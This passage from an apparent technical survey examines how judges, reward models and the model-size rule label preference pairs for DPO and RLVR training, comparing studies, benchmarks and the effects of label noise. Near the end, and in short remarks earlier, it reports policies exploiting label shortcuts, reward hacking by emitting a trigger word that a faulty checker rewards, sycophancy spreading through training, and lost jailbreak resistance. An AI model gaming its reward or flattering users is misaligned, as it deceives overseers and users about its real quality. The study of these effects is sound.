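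A student $\theta_0$ learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a weaker teacher, $\theta_r$. When the teachers agree, their effects on the student cancel. Taking all directions to have length 1, the average update moves the student along $v=\theta_c-\theta_r$. This difference points partly towards $\theta^*$ whenever $\theta_c$ is the more accurate teacher, even if the student is better than both. Training initially helps if

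$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,e_v\rangle>0.$$

The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student improves. In the second term, $e_0$ and $e_v$ represent errors and are the parts of $\theta_0$ and $v$ at right angles to $\theta^*$. Their inner product is positive when the update reinforces the student's existing mistakes.

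Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers 70% and 60%. The cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the first term is 0.096. In a space with many dimensions, the teachers' errors are almost at right angles to the student's if they are random. With 2,000 dimensions, the second term is typically about 0.013. Geng and colleagues show that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

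Real language models learn from similar text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. In this example, training becomes harmful once the correlation between the student's errors and the stronger teacher's reaches about 0.25, if the weaker teacher does not share the student's errors. If both teachers share them equally, training still helps.

The theorem also guarantees very little improvement. With unrelated errors, the student in the example reaches 80.2% accuracy at best. If training continues, the student approaches the direction of $v$, which is only 57% accurate. The proof therefore explains why the update can point in the right direction and why the stopping point matters, but not why Tülu gained six points.

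### SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and later models

Developers soon applied the rule to models that write out their reasoning before answering. *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a Hugging Face model with 3 billion parameters that can answer with or without reasoning first. For the reasoning mode, Hugging Face labeled answers from Qwen3-32B as preferred over those from Qwen3-0.6B. For the other mode, it used the judged Tülu 3 pairs. It trained the model on both sets of pairs with Anchored Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO.

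*Olmo 3* (2025) used the same two Qwen models for its reasoning version, with 200,000 prompts. The Olmo team dropped the judge because a judged pipeline needs answers from many different models, and few open models produced visible reasoning at the time. For the version that answers without reasoning, the team combined size-labelled pairs with judged pairs, and each kind added gains that the other did not. The team also included weak models in the judged pool and used the worst answer as the rejected one, according to Geng and Lambert.

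The pairs also caused some problems. Geng and Lambert recall that the model sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. It scored better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in use, which they traced to length bias. The Olmo team filtered the chosen answers for statements about the model's identity and found that stopping DPO early was important.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing Olmo 3's reasoning pairs to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Plain DPO on these pairs made the model less accurate than it had been after fine-tuning. When the mechanisms that balance the load between subnetworks were turned off, DPO improved the answers. The same recipe had not lowered accuracy in an ordinary model, so the labels probably did not cause the drop.

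These projects use the rule differently from the original experiments. Qwen3-32B is much larger than SmolLM3, so preferring its answers is close to distillation. Their success supports the rule as an easy way to label pairs, but it is weak evidence that a policy can learn from models no better than itself.

*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) examines what such pairs teach about reasoning. It concludes that the gains come from the reasoning itself rather than from whether the final answers are correct. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in reasoning quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500. However, selecting those pairs requires scoring the reasoning, which brings back much of the work the rule was meant to avoid.

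### Whatever separates the two models

The size rule rewards every habit that is more common in the larger model. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature, such as the use of bullet points, predicts the label. If the larger model's answers have the feature with probability $p_c$ and the smaller model's with probability $p_r$, then guessing from the feature alone is right with probability

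$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If a rule always prefers one model's answers to another's, a model trained on those labels can learn a shortcut, such as favoring bullet points. When the preferred model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the other in 30%, choosing the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, matches the label 80% of the time. More data from the same two models does not reduce the problem. The shortcut is less reliable when answers come from many models and a judge chooses between them, because the model that uses more bullet points does not always win.

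Their experiments showed large differences of this kind. Qwen3-4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3-0.6B on 82% of prompts. A simple classifier separated chosen from rejected answers to maths problems using 11 formatting features, without the answers' length or content. Its AUROC (where 50% is chance) was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another.

The policies trained on these pairs did poorly. On four benchmarks, OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.8 points from its original pairs, which were answers from many models labelled by a judge. With size-labelled answers to the same prompts, it lost 0.1 points on average over several pairs of models. During training, the policies ordered size-labelled pairs correctly much more often than judged ones, but their benchmark scores did not improve correspondingly. Curci and colleagues interpret this as the policies exploiting shortcuts, although pairs with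 a larger gap in quality would also be easier to order.

This contradicts Geng and colleagues' near-equal results, and the reason is unclear. Curci and colleagues did not repeat the Qwen 2.5 3B-over-1.5B recipe on Tülu. That recipe's chosen answers averaged 709 tokens, against 777 for the rejected ones, so it did not reward length as the Qwen3 pairs did. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because pairs of OLMo 2 models whose answers had balanced lengths also gave poor results.

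Using nine models instead of two, still without a judge, raised the average by 0.4 to 1.2 points for three of four policies, but the results remained well below those from judged pairs. Model variety therefore seems to matter, but it does not explain all of the original data's advantage.

Preferring the larger model's answers may also favor the less safe model. Geng and colleagues averaged three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 57.6, while the smaller 1.5B model scored 71.1. Tülu's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on pairs that preferred the 3B model's answers to the 1.5B model's. Training on the original Tülu 3 pairs lowered it less, to 79.1.

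Geng and colleagues attribute the extra damage to the 3B model's weakness. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Tülu also fell to 82.0 with the Llama pairs, even though the larger Llama was the more resistant of the two. They suspect that the Tülu 3 prompts, which all these datasets share, also contribute.

Such traits may spread even when the prompts are unrelated to them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports this for the tendency to agree with users, in experiments that included pairs with Qwen3-32B's answer preferred over Qwen3-0.6B's.

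### What the smaller model contributes

Much of the rule's value may come from the rejected answers. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of rejected answers by varying only their source and keeping the chosen answers fixed. The chosen answers were GPT-4o programs that passed every test, and each rejected program failed at least one, so the tests confirmed the labels.

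For policies with 7 to 72 billion parameters, rejected programs from smaller models always worked better than rejected programs from the policy itself or from the original model of the same size. When Cai and colleagues gradually replaced rejected programs from the original 14B model with ones from Llama 1B, a 14B policy's success rate on new coding problems rose from 59.7% to 63.3%. This is further evidence against Pan and colleagues' finding that rejected answers matter little.

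Part of the benefit did not depend on the particular mistakes in the rejected programs. Cai and colleagues attached these programs to the wrong prompts, then also shuffled the code, and in both cases the programs still helped more than gibberish of the same length. Rejected programs that the policy was unlikely to write also worked better than likely ones. A policy's own failed program may be nearly correct, so making it less probable can also suppress good code, while a small model's failed program has less in common with what the policy writes.

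### Where the rule does not apply

To use the size rule, developers must already know which of two models is better. Parameter count is usually a good guide within one model family, but it is unreliable across families. Gemma 2 2B, for example, outperforms Qwen1.5 4B. Curci and colleagues instead sorted the nine models in their experiment into three tiers by their scores on tests of instruction following, maths and coding. This takes little work, but the ranking then depends on people, who wrote most of those tests and their correct answers.

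The rule also cannot rank two answers from the same policy, which is the judge's main task in most self-improving methods. Developers can still apply the rule by using the policy as the larger model. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B, which raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, and further rounds may add little because widening the gap between the policy and the smaller model stops helping after a certain point.

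## Experiments that change only the judge

Geng and colleagues could test GPT-4o against the size rule because they relabelled the same pairs and changed nothing else. Few comparisons of judges are this well controlled. In the rest, when policies trained with different judges score differently, the cause may be the judge or another difference between the runs.

### What has to stay the same

A fair comparison keeps the seed model, the prompts, the candidate answers, the number of pairs, the training settings and the final test the same for every judge. Some of these can affect the score more than the judge does.

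The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, can also affect the results. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at three learning rates. The resulting policies reached length-controlled (LC) win rates of 38.8%, 44.6% and 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The highest rate also cut accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 78.5% to 57.4%. Using one learning rate for every judge doesn't fully solve the problem, because a rate that suits one judge's pairs may be too high for another's. Giving each judge the same number of tuning runs is fairer but takes more compute.

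Different groups report different scores for the same model, even without further training. *SimPO* reports an LC win rate of 26.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lists 22.9% but also reports 24.6% from the researchers' own evaluation. They suspect the discrepancy comes from a different template, the fixed text around each prompt.

Judges also produce different numbers of preference pairs from the same answers. Frequent ties leave fewer pairs if developers drop tied pairs, but can produce more under the rule in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which allows up to two rejected answers when several share the lowest score.

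Researchers can either have each judge relabel the same fixed set of pairs or let each judge select its own pairs from a fixed pool of answers. In the egg example, the self-judge and the reward model would label the pair of B and C the same way, but they select different pairs from the four answers. Selection is closer to how developers use judges, while relabelling separates the effect of a judge's verdicts from the effect of which pairs it selects.

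Comparisons between published methods do not meet most of these conditions. Meta-Rewarding reports that its policy's 39.4% is slightly above the 38.8% of SPPO, which used PairRM as an outside judge. The gap is not evidence that self-judging works better than PairRM, because the two projects used different prompts, losses, numbers of rounds and length rules, and only one first fine-tuned the model on grading examples.

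A method may also lead the rankings because it started from a better model. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a Qwen3-4B policy trained with a Skywork reward model reached an LC win rate of 80.9%, a record for AlpacaEval's community leaderboard. The seed model already scored 59.4%, and a different training algorithm reached 77.1% with the same reward model. The researchers also chose an early checkpoint because later ones scored lower on AlpacaEval.

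Training a policy for every judge takes a lot of compute, so some researchers compare only the answers that judges select. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), each judge picks the winners from four random pairs of a policy's answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 grades the winners on creative writing. The paper acknowledges that training a separate policy with each judge would be a stronger test.

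### From a checklist to a preference pair

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) comes close to a fair comparison. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five labelling judges, using prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Their own method scores answers against yes-or-no questions written for each prompt:

1. Four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answer the prompt.
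2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads their answers and lists the ways an answer could fail. It phrases each as a yes-or-no question and gives it a weight from 0 to 100.
3. The researchers add one question to every list, with a weight of 100, about whether the answer addresses the request directly and suits its context. In early experiments without it, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer.
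4. The policy writes two answers. The 72B model scores each answer on each question from 0 to 100, and the researchers average 25 such scores.
5. If a program can check the question, such as whether a certain word appears, its result (0 or 100) counts as much as the model's average.

An answer's total score is the weighted average $S=\sum_i w_i s_i/\sum_i w_i$, where $s_i$ is its score on question $i$ and $w_i$ is that question's weight. Suppose a prompt asks for exactly three sentences on how to boil an egg with a soft yolk. The weights and scores below are invented.

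| Question | Weight | Answer P | Answer Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would these steps give a soft yolk? | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Are there exactly three sentences? | 50 | 40 (model 80, program 0) | 92.5 (model 85, program 100) |
| Is the answer direct and suited to its context? | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Weighted average | | 82.0 | 82.5 |

Q becomes the chosen answer by half a point. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any one question. This pair could be kept because its answers differ by 52.5 points on the second question. A pair can therefore pass the filter with a clear difference on one requirement, even if neither answer is clearly better overall.

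Labelling all the prompts took about four days on eight H100 GPUs, compared with three hours to train a policy. Cutting the scores per question from 25 to 5 reduced the labelling time by more than half and kept much of the benefit.

### Five judges for one policy

The other judges were two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM, and the same 72B model with two simpler prompts. One prompt used UltraFeedback's four aspects. With the other, the model gave a single score from 0 to 100, again averaged over 25 samples. All five policies were trained with DPO. The first table gives their results on general chat benchmarks.

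| Labelling judge | AlpacaEval raw | AlpacaEval LC | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.5 | 36.2 | 51.3 | 42.8 |
| Skywork | 44.8 | 41.5 | 55.1 | 50.3 |
| ArmoRM | 37.6 | 38.1 | 50.8 | 46.4 |
| 72B, four aspects | 33.7 | 38.7 | 52.8 | 47.9 |
| 72B, single score | 28.8 | 33.4 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
| 72B, checklist | 36.2 | 37.1 | 54.6 | 48.4 |

The other benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions. IFEval uses requirements that a program can check. InFoBench breaks each prompt into separate requirements, and FollowBench adds up to five constraints to a prompt. FollowBench's soft rate is the share of constraints met, and its hard rate is the share of answers that meet all of them.

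| Labelling judge | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench, soft | FollowBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 71.4 |
| Skywork | 76.4 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 69.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 70.4 |
| 72B, four aspects | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 72.6 |
| 72B, single score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 70.3 |
| 72B, checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 75.3 |

Skywork is clearly the best judge by AlpacaEval, where the Skywork policy leads the checklist policy by 8.6 raw points and 4.4 length-controlled points. On Arena-Hard, the lead is only 0.5 points, or 1.9 with style control, and neither difference is conclusive. On IFEval and FollowBench, the Skywork policy scores below the untrained model, while the checklist policy scores highest.

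The paper's title is therefore true only of prompts with explicit requirements. A checklist also resembles these benchmarks, since both divide a prompt into requirements and test them one by one. Some of the checklist policy's advantage probably comes from this match between the labels and the tests.

Fine-tuning the policy on the 72B model's answers lowered the policy's Arena-Hard score to 32.6, so in this setup the 72B model was more useful as a judge than as a source of training examples.

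The experiment changed more than the judge. The checklist scores and the reward models each determined which 40% of the pairs to keep, and the four-aspect run used a lower minimum learning rate because the researchers found it worked slightly better. They report no repeated runs and attribute small differences on IFEval to noise.

Two of the printed results are also inconsistent. Skywork's IFEval average is given as 76.0, but its four component scores average 76.4. The four-aspect prompt's hard rate of 72.6 is doubtful because its five level scores average 70.1 and three of them match those in the single-score row.

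The researchers also tested three of the judges on RewardBench.

| Judge | Chat, hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| ArmoRM | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| 72B, checklist | 80.7 | 71.4 | 88.5 |

The checklist scores are weakest on safety, and the researchers do not recommend them as a substitute for safety training.

### Two prompts for the same judge

With the same 72B model as the judge, the four-aspect prompt gave an LC win rate of 38.7% and the single-score prompt gave 33.4%. This 5.3-point gap is larger than the 3.4-point gap between the two reward models, which differ in size, design and training data. The untrained model's LC win rate falls between these two results, so training with the single-score prompt lowered it.

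The paper's examples suggest why. One prompt asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?". When asked for a single score, the model gave 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled string of fragments from several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0. The Skywork reward model sometimes made the opposite error, scoring two acceptable sentences containing the word "dense" 33.1 and 8.0 although they differ little in quality.

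The ranking of the two prompts is less consistent on instruction-following tests. The four-aspect policy led by 3.9 points on InFoBench but was slightly behind on IFEval and on FollowBench's soft rate.

When the 72B model wrote its checklists from the prompt alone, without sample answers, the trained policy's hard rate on FollowBench was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full method. InFoBench scores barely changed.

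An experiment with a prompted judge tests one model with one set of instructions. If a reward model beats that judge, a better prompt might reverse the result.

The best version of a judge can also depend on the seed model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding the checking programs raised the hard rate from 73.8% to 75.3%. For the base version of the same model, which had not learned to follow instructions, they lowered the hard rate from 55.3% to 51.7% and the LC win rate from 13.9% to 10.5%.

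### Replacing PairRM with ArmoRM

*SimPO* first used PairRM to rank Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to UltraFeedback prompts, then switched to the much larger ArmoRM in July 2024. *AlphaPO* (2025) includes separate runs with each judge. The table gives LC win rates.

| Run | PairRM | ArmoRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original | 40.3 | 48.2 | 7.9 |
| DPO, rerun | 39.2 | 47.2 | 8.0 |
| SimPO, original | 44.7 | 53.7 | 9.0 |
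| SimPO, rerun | 42.1 | 51.7 | 9.6 |

The original SimPO comparison changed more than the judge, because the developers also reset two constants in SimPO's loss. But DPO, which does not use the same constants, gained nearly as much. The developers also tried seven other losses, and ArmoRM led to a higher LC win rate with every one, by 1.0 to 11.2 points. This is the best-supported ranking of two judges in the field, because it held across losses and research groups.

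Switching judges raised the original DPO policy's Arena-Hard score by 2.6 points and the SimPO policy's by 2.7. SimPO's raw AlpacaEval win rate rose from 40.5% to 47.5% while its answers became slightly shorter, so length can't explain that gain.

A better judge did not prevent other damage. DPO lowered Llama 3's GSM8K accuracy from 68.7% to 49.8% with PairRM's labels and to 54.5% with ArmoRM's. (The untrained score differs from the 78.5% above because the developers used another test setup.)

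### How much repeated runs differ

Small differences between judges may come from variation between training runs. Three groups ran ordinary DPO with the same seed model and labelling judge and got different LC win rates. The original run gave 40.3%, the AlphaPO run gave 39.2%, and *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), which used the SimPO project's public PairRM-labelled dataset, reports 41.8%.

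All three policies answered the same test prompts, so the spread must come from training settings, random seeds and evaluation details. The standard deviations of about 1.4 points in *SimPO* and *AlphaPO* measure only variation between test prompts.

The three results have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the difference between two single runs would have one of about $1.3\sqrt2\approx1.9$, and a gap would have to exceed about 3.7 points to be significant at the 95% level. Three results give only a rough estimate, and repeated runs by one group with fixed settings would probably vary less. Still, ArmoRM's advantage over PairRM is well above this threshold. The 5.3-point gap between the two 72B prompts also exceeds it, but the 3.4-point gap between Skywork and ArmoRM does not. Averaging three runs per judge would lower the threshold to about 2.1 points.

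Some setups are far less stable. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma 2B for harmlessness with online DPO, using random pairs of the model's own answers. Some runs collapsed, so the change in average benchmark accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 to 16 points between runs, depending on the judge. With that much variation, a single run per judge would be almost useless for comparing judges.

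### A large prompted judge and a small tuned one

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) compared two judges in an unusual setting, where the policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, was still learning from ordinary text. The policy read part of a document and wrote eight continuations of 128 tokens. The judge compared them in pairs, and online DPO trained the policy to prefer the continuation with the most wins over the one with the fewest.

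One judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which received only written instructions. The other was Llama 3.1 8B, which Tan and colleagues had trained as a judge. They used Llama 3.3 70B to spoil the ends of real passages, then trained the smaller model on about 75,000 examples to prefer the originals.

| Labelling judge | Quality win rate | Coherence | Average of standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.1 | 47.6 |
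| Tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 72.1 | 72.7 | 49.6 |
| Prompted GPT-OSS-120B | 84.3 | 86.8 | 51.1 |

The policy trained with the larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored higher on every measure, but GPT-OSS-120B also judged quality and coherence in testing, and it used the same quality prompt as in training. On the standard benchmarks, which have known answers and need no judge, training with the larger judge raised the policy's score by 3.5 points, and training with the small judge raised it by 2.0. The small judge therefore produced more than half the larger judge's gain, even though it had learned to detect artificial damage rather than the more natural faults in the policy's writing.

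### The policy against an outside judge

Meta-Rewarding includes one direct test of self-judging against a reward model. Replacing the Llama 3 8B self-judge with Starling-RM-34B for one round of training gave an LC win rate of 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for the Meta-Rewarding method and 25.5% before the round. The paper suggests that Starling's preference for long answers may have caused the poor result, but it doesn't report the raw win rate or the average length, which would help to check this.

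The 27.9% policy had also trained on pairs of judgements. A closer comparison is self-judging without that extra training, which reached 26.9%, 2.3 points above Starling. With a single run of each, that lead is too small to be conclusive. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with only 61.7% of the self-judge's preferences between the answers it rated best and worst. The experiment shows that a larger, specialised judge does not necessarily help, but it does not show that self-judging is better than using a reward model.

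In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference between self-judging and stronger judges. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on medical and scientific questions, each with a written rubric, and the judge answered "True" or "False" for each criterion. The self-judge was a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. Their method uses the judge's gradients to estimate which tokens influenced the verdict and spreads the reward accordingly.

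| Labelling judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| The policy itself (1.5B) | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 | 34.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 | 45.3 |

Training with the self-judge raised the average score on the four tests by 10.3 points, while the best outside judge added only another 0.7. Qwen3-30B also graded the tests, which should have favoured the policy it helped to train.

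The rubrics probably explain much of this. A small model may be unable to decide which of two medical answers is better but able to check whether an answer tells the patient to see a doctor. The policy judged the answers in this experiment but did not supply the rubrics. The training also used reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs, so the result may not hold for DPO.

Tan and colleagues also found that a model could learn to check its own answers well. They trained their 1.4B policy to write a safety verdict after each answer, using a stronger judge's verdicts as examples. When the policy used its own verdicts to select from eight of its answers, 98.2% of its selections were safe, compared with 99.4% when GPT-OSS-120B selected. They tested only selection, without further training on the selected answers, and the policy had learned much of its judging skill from the stronger judge.

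### Which rankings recur

Replacing a weak reward model with a stronger one consistently helped in the PairRM and ArmoRM experiments. These experiments all used Llama 3 8B and similar prompts, so the gain may be larger or smaller in other settings. There is weaker evidence, such as Lee and colleagues' PaLM 2 experiments, that larger prompted judges train better policies than smaller ones.

Self-judging does not rank consistently against outside judges. It did better than Starling, but Zhou and colleagues' Mistral policy scored five LC points higher with a Skywork reward model than with prompted self-judging. In the CREAM experiments, the outside judge did much better than self-judging with Llama 2 and slightly worse with Llama 3. These studies used different seed models, self-judging methods and outside judges.

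The choice of benchmark matters most when comparing reward models with prompted judges. In the checklist study, Skywork led on AlpacaEval, while the 72B model with checklists led on instruction following. Skywork beat ArmoRM on both chat benchmarks but trailed it on InFoBench and FollowBench. AlpacaEval can also show a difference that other tests do not, as it did for GPT-4o's labels and the size rule.

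A judge's benchmark score also does not reliably predict how good the policies trained on its labels will be. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Llama 3.1 outscored its prompted judges on RewardBench 2. But in early experiments, policies trained on the Skywork model's scores became significantly worse, so the paper uses a prompted Qwen3-235B instead.

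## Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

A judge that agrees more often with reference labels does not always train a better policy. The checklist judge, for example, scored below the Skywork reward model on RewardBench but trained a policy that followed instructions better. Researchers often measure only agreement because it takes minutes, while training a policy on the judge's labels and testing it can take days.

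### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

*RewardBench* (2024) tests whether a judge prefers the better of two answers to prompts about chat, reasoning and safety, so guessing gives 50%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. Most of its 1,865 prompts are previously unused questions from chatbot users. In five of the six subject areas, the judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. A judge that is right about 90% of pairs would pick the good answer only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The sixth area, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The judge should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

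Malik and colleagues then tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model selects answers. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers, so the benchmark is a good guide for this use.

A judge's accuracy was a much poorer guide to the results of training. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same Tülu model with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 scores in the table come from a different set of tests.

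| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu models | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tülu, flipped preferences (first) | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu, flipped preferences (second) | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tülu, flipped preferences (third) | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Two built on Tülu, with unrelated training prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
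| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark identified the bad reward models but did not correctly rank the decent ones. The nine reward models in the first row differ by 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. A Llama-based reward model did best on both RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 selection but barely improved the policy.

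Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same family as the policy, and advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. However, they report the best checkpoint from each run, which may hide any over-optimization late in training, where a more accurate reward model should have an advantage.

### A judge that is often wrong

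Meta-Rewarding presents the opposite puzzle. Its policy's length-controlled (LC) win rate rose by 16.5 points over four rounds, although its judge often disagreed with GPT-4 Turbo. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports two tests on the seed model's answers:

- On 170 pairs for which GPT-4 Turbo gave the same verdict in both orders, the final judge agreed with it 57.4% of the time. The seed model had agreed 56.0% of the time.
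- When the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with its ranking 64.5% of the time.

The first result has a standard error of 3.8 points, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. Earlier versions of the judge, not the final one, labelled the training pairs, and they scored between 60% and 63% on the second test. GPT-4 Turbo, whose judgments differed from many of those labels, was also the test judge on AlpacaEval, where it still preferred the policy trained on them.

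Ties explain part of this. Both figures count a tie as half an agreement. Without ties, the second rises to 79.3% agreement between the self-judge and GPT-4 Turbo. Its values with and without ties imply that about half the pairs were ties, presumably because GPT-4 Turbo's verdict changed with the order of the answers.

### What random errors do to DPO

The rest of the explanation is that DPO can tolerate many random errors. Suppose the judge marks the wrong answer in a random share $e$ of the pairs. Let $m$ be the implicit reward of the truly better answer minus that of the worse one. The average loss and its slope are

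$$\mathcal L_e(m)=-(1-e)\log\sigma(m)-e\log\sigma(-m),\qquad \frac{d\mathcal L_e}{dm}=\sigma(m)-(1-e).$$

At the start of training $m=0$, and the slope is $-\tfrac12(1-2e)$, compared with $-\tfrac12$ for perfect labels. The errors therefore shrink the update by a factor of $1-2e$ but leave its direction unchanged as long as $e$ is below one half. The slope reaches zero when $\sigma(m)=1-e$, which gives an optimal margin of

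$$m^*=\log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

| Share of labels flipped | Size of first update | Optimal margin | Change in probability ratio ($\beta=0.1$) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | unlimited | unlimited | 1× |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.39 | about 1,000,000× | 2.8× |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 58× | 25× |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | none | no number is enough |

The fourth column shows how much training multiplies the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's. Even with 40% of the labels wrong, this ratio becomes 58 times larger. The last column, $1/(1-2e)^2$, is roughly how many times as many pairs are needed for the average update to stand out from the variation between pairs as clearly as it would with no wrong labels. Needing more pairs is the main drawback of random errors, and it is a small one when labels cost almost nothing. If GPT-4o's choices are correct, the model-size rule, which matched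 them on 80.5% of pairs, is close to the second row.

The calculation describes an average over many similar pairs. In practice each pair usually has one label, and if that label is wrong, a policy trained on the pair repeatedly may memorise the mistake.

In experiments, flipping some of the preference labels made DPO-trained models worse. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a DPO policy trained with 10% of its labels flipped won 45.9% of comparisons against one trained on clean labels, and a policy trained with 30% flipped won 34.5%. The size of the drop depends on the task. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 80% to 70% on a helpfulness dataset and from 51% to 29% on summaries.

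The same factor appears in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in these rewards. The training signal is multiplied by one minus the rate of wrong acceptances minus the rate of wrong rejections, which is $1-2e$ when the two rates are equal. In one of the studies, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards flipped, which the formula does not predict.

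### Errors that all point the same way

Two equally accurate judges can train a policy to behave differently. Suppose the better answer is the longer one in half the pairs. Judge A is wrong on a random 20% of all pairs. Judge B is always right when the better answer is longer, and wrong 40% of the time when it is shorter. Both are 80% accurate. Judge A chooses the longer answer in 50% of pairs, so its labels favor neither longer nor shorter answers. Judge B chooses the longer answer in 70% of pairs, so its labels push the policy toward longer answers.

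Collecting more pairs averages out judge A's mistakes but makes judge B's preference for long answers clearer. Under Pan and colleagues' formula, with $\beta=1$ and answers that differ only in length, judge B's labels raise the share of long answers from 50% to 84% in one round. A second round with the same imbalance would raise it to 97%.

Methods that correct for random noise may not help when labels are biased in one direction. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on preference pairs after flipping some labels to favour shorter answers. When they flipped 20% or more of the labels, Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed to withstand noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO.

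The most damaging errors are those the policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it. The harm therefore depends on how often the policy happens to produce the trigger and how much reward it gets for doing so, and an agreement score measures neither. A policy has many more chances to find such triggers in repeated rounds of fresh answers than in a fixed set of pairs.

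### Correct rankings that teach slowly

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that reinforcement learning also depends on reward variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi}\bigl[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\bigr]$$

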